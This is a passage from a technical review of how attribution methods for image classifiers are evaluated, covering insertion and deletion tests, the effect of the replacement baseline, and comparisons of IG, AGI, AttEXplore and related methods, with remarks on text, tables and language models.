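The papers also summarise their gains in different ways. In the AttEXplore paper, Zhu and colleagues report an increase of 4.89% over AGI on Inception-v3, which is a difference in percentage points and equals a relative gain of 11.5%. They also report an average lead of 20.59% over the other methods, but that figure matches their table only if the average leaves out AGI and Grad-CAM, the two strongest competitors on this insertion test. For the group's next method, Local Attribution, they report an average improvement of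 38.21%. These percentages can't be compared, and a ranking that combined scores from several papers would be no more reliable.

### The baseline inside the deletion test

A deletion test needs something to put in place of the deleted pixels, so it has a baseline of its own. For a linear model, it is possible to work out exactly which attribution this favours. If the test replaces feature $i$ with the value $r_i$, the logit falls by

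$$w_i\,(x_i - r_i).$$

Removing the features with the largest falls first gives the best deletion score. On a linear model, each feature's fall equals its IG score with $r$ as the baseline, so no method can beat IG with a black baseline if the test paints deleted pixels black and measures the logit.

In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024) prove that when deleted features are set to zero, the best methods are IG with a zero baseline, gradient times input, occlusion and RISE. The last two work by hiding parts of the input.

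They also claim that the plain gradient and SmoothGrad are best if the test adds random noise between 0 and 1 to each deleted feature. The proof has a sign error. This noise raises a feature by ½ on average, which raises the logit if the weight is positive. On the small classifier, deleting $x_1$ first raises the average logit from 1 to 2, while deleting $x_2$ first raises it only to 1.5. Both orders end at 2.5. Lower scores are better on this test, so the best ranking puts $x_2$ first, although $x_1$ has the larger weight. This is the reverse of the gradient's ranking. Their broader conclusion still holds, because the best ranking still depends on which of the two replacements the test uses.

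The main experiment used a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. Picard and colleagues calculated deletion scores for more than 15 attribution methods on over 2,000 pictures, then repeated the calculation with other replacements. They tried eleven in total, covering 14,000 explanations:

- a single colour: black, a random colour, the average or median colour of the dataset, or the average colour of the picture;
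- uniform or Gaussian noise;
- pixels shuffled across the whole picture or within a small area;
- scrambled frequencies, which alter either the strength or the position of the picture's wave patterns.

The ranking of the methods under the deletion test changed greatly depending on what replaced the deleted pixels. It also changed greatly for a vision transformer, in a test with nine replacements and 6,000 explanations. Researchers can therefore favour a method, deliberately or not, by choosing a particular replacement.

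Rankings under the insertion test were much more stable than this on the ResNet, but only slightly more stable on the transformer. Picard and colleagues also found a reason not to trust the stability on the ResNet. They measured how unfamiliar each altered picture was to the network, using the distance between its hidden representation and that of the nearest training picture. On average, 80% of the insertion score came from pictures far from the training data, whereas 80% of the deletion score came from pictures close to it. The insertion test starts from a picture made entirely of the replacement, so it rewards methods that quickly turn this into something the network recognises.

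This matters for the adversarial methods because their strongest results are insertion scores. In the AttEXplore paper, Zhu and colleagues consider insertion the more important test because deleting a few pixels can act like an adversarial attack. Picard and colleagues' results suggest that insertion has a problem at least as serious, so neither score seems reliable enough to outweigh a bad result on the other.

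One proposed solution is to subtract the deletion score from the insertion score. Picard and colleagues tested this with ten replacements and twelve methods, and the rankings still depended on the replacement.

### A replacement that the network finds empty

Picard and colleagues want a replacement that removes information while keeping the picture similar to the training data. Among the usual replacements, those that remove more information also take the picture further from that data. Many also don't work as blank inputs. When the researchers filled a whole picture with one, the network often assigned it to a class with high confidence.

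Their solution is to search for a picture that switches off the network's last hidden layer:

$$\varphi^* = \arg\min_{\varphi}\ \big\| f_\ell\big(\mathcal{F}^{-1}(r e^{i\varphi})\big)\big\|_2^2 .$$

Here $f_\ell$ gives the values in that layer, and $\mathcal{F}^{-1}$ turns a set of frequencies back into a picture. The search changes only the phases $\varphi$, which determine where the wave patterns fall. It holds the frequencies' strengths $r$ at their average over the dataset, which keeps the picture fairly natural.

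This replacement offered a better compromise between removing information and staying familiar. That is useful, but it doesn't show that the replacement ranks attribution methods more accurately. The search may not find the best solution, and even if the whole picture is empty, a patch of it may not be when placed inside a photograph. The pictures also differed greatly across nine networks, so each network needs its own test.

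Like BIG and AGI, the solution uses an algorithm to make a choice that somebody used to make by hand, but Picard and colleagues insist on using the same replacement for every picture. They illustrate the reason with a network that recognises huskies by the snow behind them. If an image generator fills in the deleted areas to match their surroundings, it replaces the snow with more snow, and the network keeps all the evidence it was using.

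The test's baseline can also influence the attributions themselves, even for a method that avoids a hand-picked baseline, if the method is tuned on test scores. Zhu and colleagues chose the attack for AttEXplore++ by comparing test scores, and Yavari and colleagues chose their frequency weights the same way. A different test baseline might have led them to different settings, and so to different heatmaps.

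### What the tests can show

Insertion and deletion scores measure how a network's output changes as pixels are added or removed in the order an attribution method ranks them. A method that does no better than a random order has probably failed. But the scores use only the order of the pixels, so they can't be used to check whether a pixel's attribution of 0.3 should have been 0.1. They also measure the effect of removing many pixels together. As Wang and colleagues point out, a dog remains recognisable without one or two of its pixels, so the importance of a single pixel is hard to test by deleting it.

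Retraining the network after each round of deletion would ensure that it had been trained on pictures like the altered ones. But retraining takes a lot of computation, and the result describes the retrained network, which may rely on different pixels than the original network does.

Scoring attributions against bounding boxes avoids altering the pictures, but it can't show which pixels the network used. In one of Sundararajan and colleagues' examples, IG highlighted the leaf under a cabbage butterfly as well as the butterfly. A box around the butterfly would count the leaf as an error, although the network may well have used it. A box test can also pass a misleading attribution. Wang and colleagues describe a network that mistakes a husky for a wolf because of snow. An attribution method that partly redraws the picture will highlight the husky and pass the test, even though the snow caused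 the mistake.

Sundararajan and colleagues turned to axioms because they could not think of a test that would show whether a bad result came from unnatural test pictures, a badly behaved network, or a bad attribution method. But several methods can satisfy the same axioms and still disagree. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six attribution methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

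### Comparisons by other groups

The largest test of AGI by researchers outside the group that developed it covered all 50,000 pictures in the ImageNet validation set. Yang, Akhtar and colleagues, in *Local Path Integration for Attribution*, tried to give every method the same amount of computation. IG used 20 points, Expected Gradients used 20 training pictures, and AGI used 20 steps towards a single random class. They replaced deleted pixels with a mean value instead of black. Each cell gives insertion first and then deletion, as a fraction of the network's original output:

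| Method | VGG-16 | ResNet-34 |
|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.227 / 0.227 | 0.355 / 0.356 |
| Plain gradient | 0.418 / 0.204 | 0.487 / 0.175 |
| IG | 0.425 / 0.222 | 0.489 / 0.425 |
| Expected Gradients | 0.443 / 0.180 | 0.526 / 0.259 |
| AGI | 0.484 / 0.184 | 0.531 / 0.278 |
| Local Path Integration | 0.487 / 0.175 | 0.547 / 0.257 |

AGI beats IG on every score, including deletion, where IG did better in Pan and colleagues' own tests. One would expect this if black replacement pixels had favoured IG's black baseline in those tests, although the networks and other settings also differed. IG's deletion score on ResNet-34 is worse than that of a random order. This is strange for a method with a good insertion score, and the figure may be a misprint.

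AGI's advantage over baselines from the training data is much smaller. On both networks, it beats Expected Gradients on insertion but loses to it on deletion.

Yang and colleagues' method, Local Path Integration, does slightly better than AGI on all four scores, and it doesn't use adversarial examples. It groups the training pictures by the network's outputs, then uses pictures from the input's own group as baselines. A nearby baseline is meant to keep distant, unrelated parts of the model out of the explanation. BIG has a similar aim, so a nearby baseline may help even without an adversarial attack. But Yang and colleagues overstate their results when they say that their method consistently beats all the others, because the plain gradient has the best deletion score on ResNet-34.

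More recent results are also mixed. In July 2026, Schut and colleagues compared their averaging method with nine configurations of existing methods on three image networks, and it had the best deletion score on all three. Their method measures changes on images that combine pixels from the input and a chosen baseline, much as a deletion test does, so it would have an advantage if the test used the same baseline. On retina scans, the 2026 study from Vienna found little difference between AGI and AttEXplore.

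The *ABE* toolkit from Zhu and colleagues runs many of these methods through the same code, which removes some of the differences that make separate papers hard to compare. But the same group also developed MFABA and AttEXplore, so a test by an outside group would still be valuable.

### Text, tables and language models

Almost all of this evidence comes from images. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that they tested MFABA only on conventional image datasets. In the later *ABE* tests on film reviews, the adversarial methods had deletion scores several times worse than IG's. *IG2*, which starts from a reference example, improved on IG's insertion score for questions by only 0.005.

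For text, a network represents each word as a list of numbers called an embedding. An attack can change the prediction by shifting those numbers slightly, but text is difficult because the shifted embedding usually doesn't correspond to any word. IG's usual baseline for text, an embedding of zeros, isn't a word either, but Sundararajan and colleagues give a reason for using it that doesn't apply to adversarial embeddings. They say training tends to give unimportant words small embeddings, so zero is a natural limit for a word that doesn't matter.

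Tables cause similar problems. If a column codes categories as whole numbers, an attack may stop at 0.4, which matches no category. It may also produce an impossible combination, such as a 20-year-old with 30 years of work experience. An attack could avoid both problems, but somebody would have to specify the valid values and combinations for each table.

There seem to be no published tests of BIG, AGI, MFABA or AttEXplore on large language models that generate text. Such a model chooses each word or word fragment from many thousands of candidates, so it has a decision boundary for every pair of them. An untargeted attack might stop as soon as "large" becomes more likely than "big", which would explain very little about the meaning of the answer. A targeted attack could aim for a more informative alternative, but the user would have to choose it.
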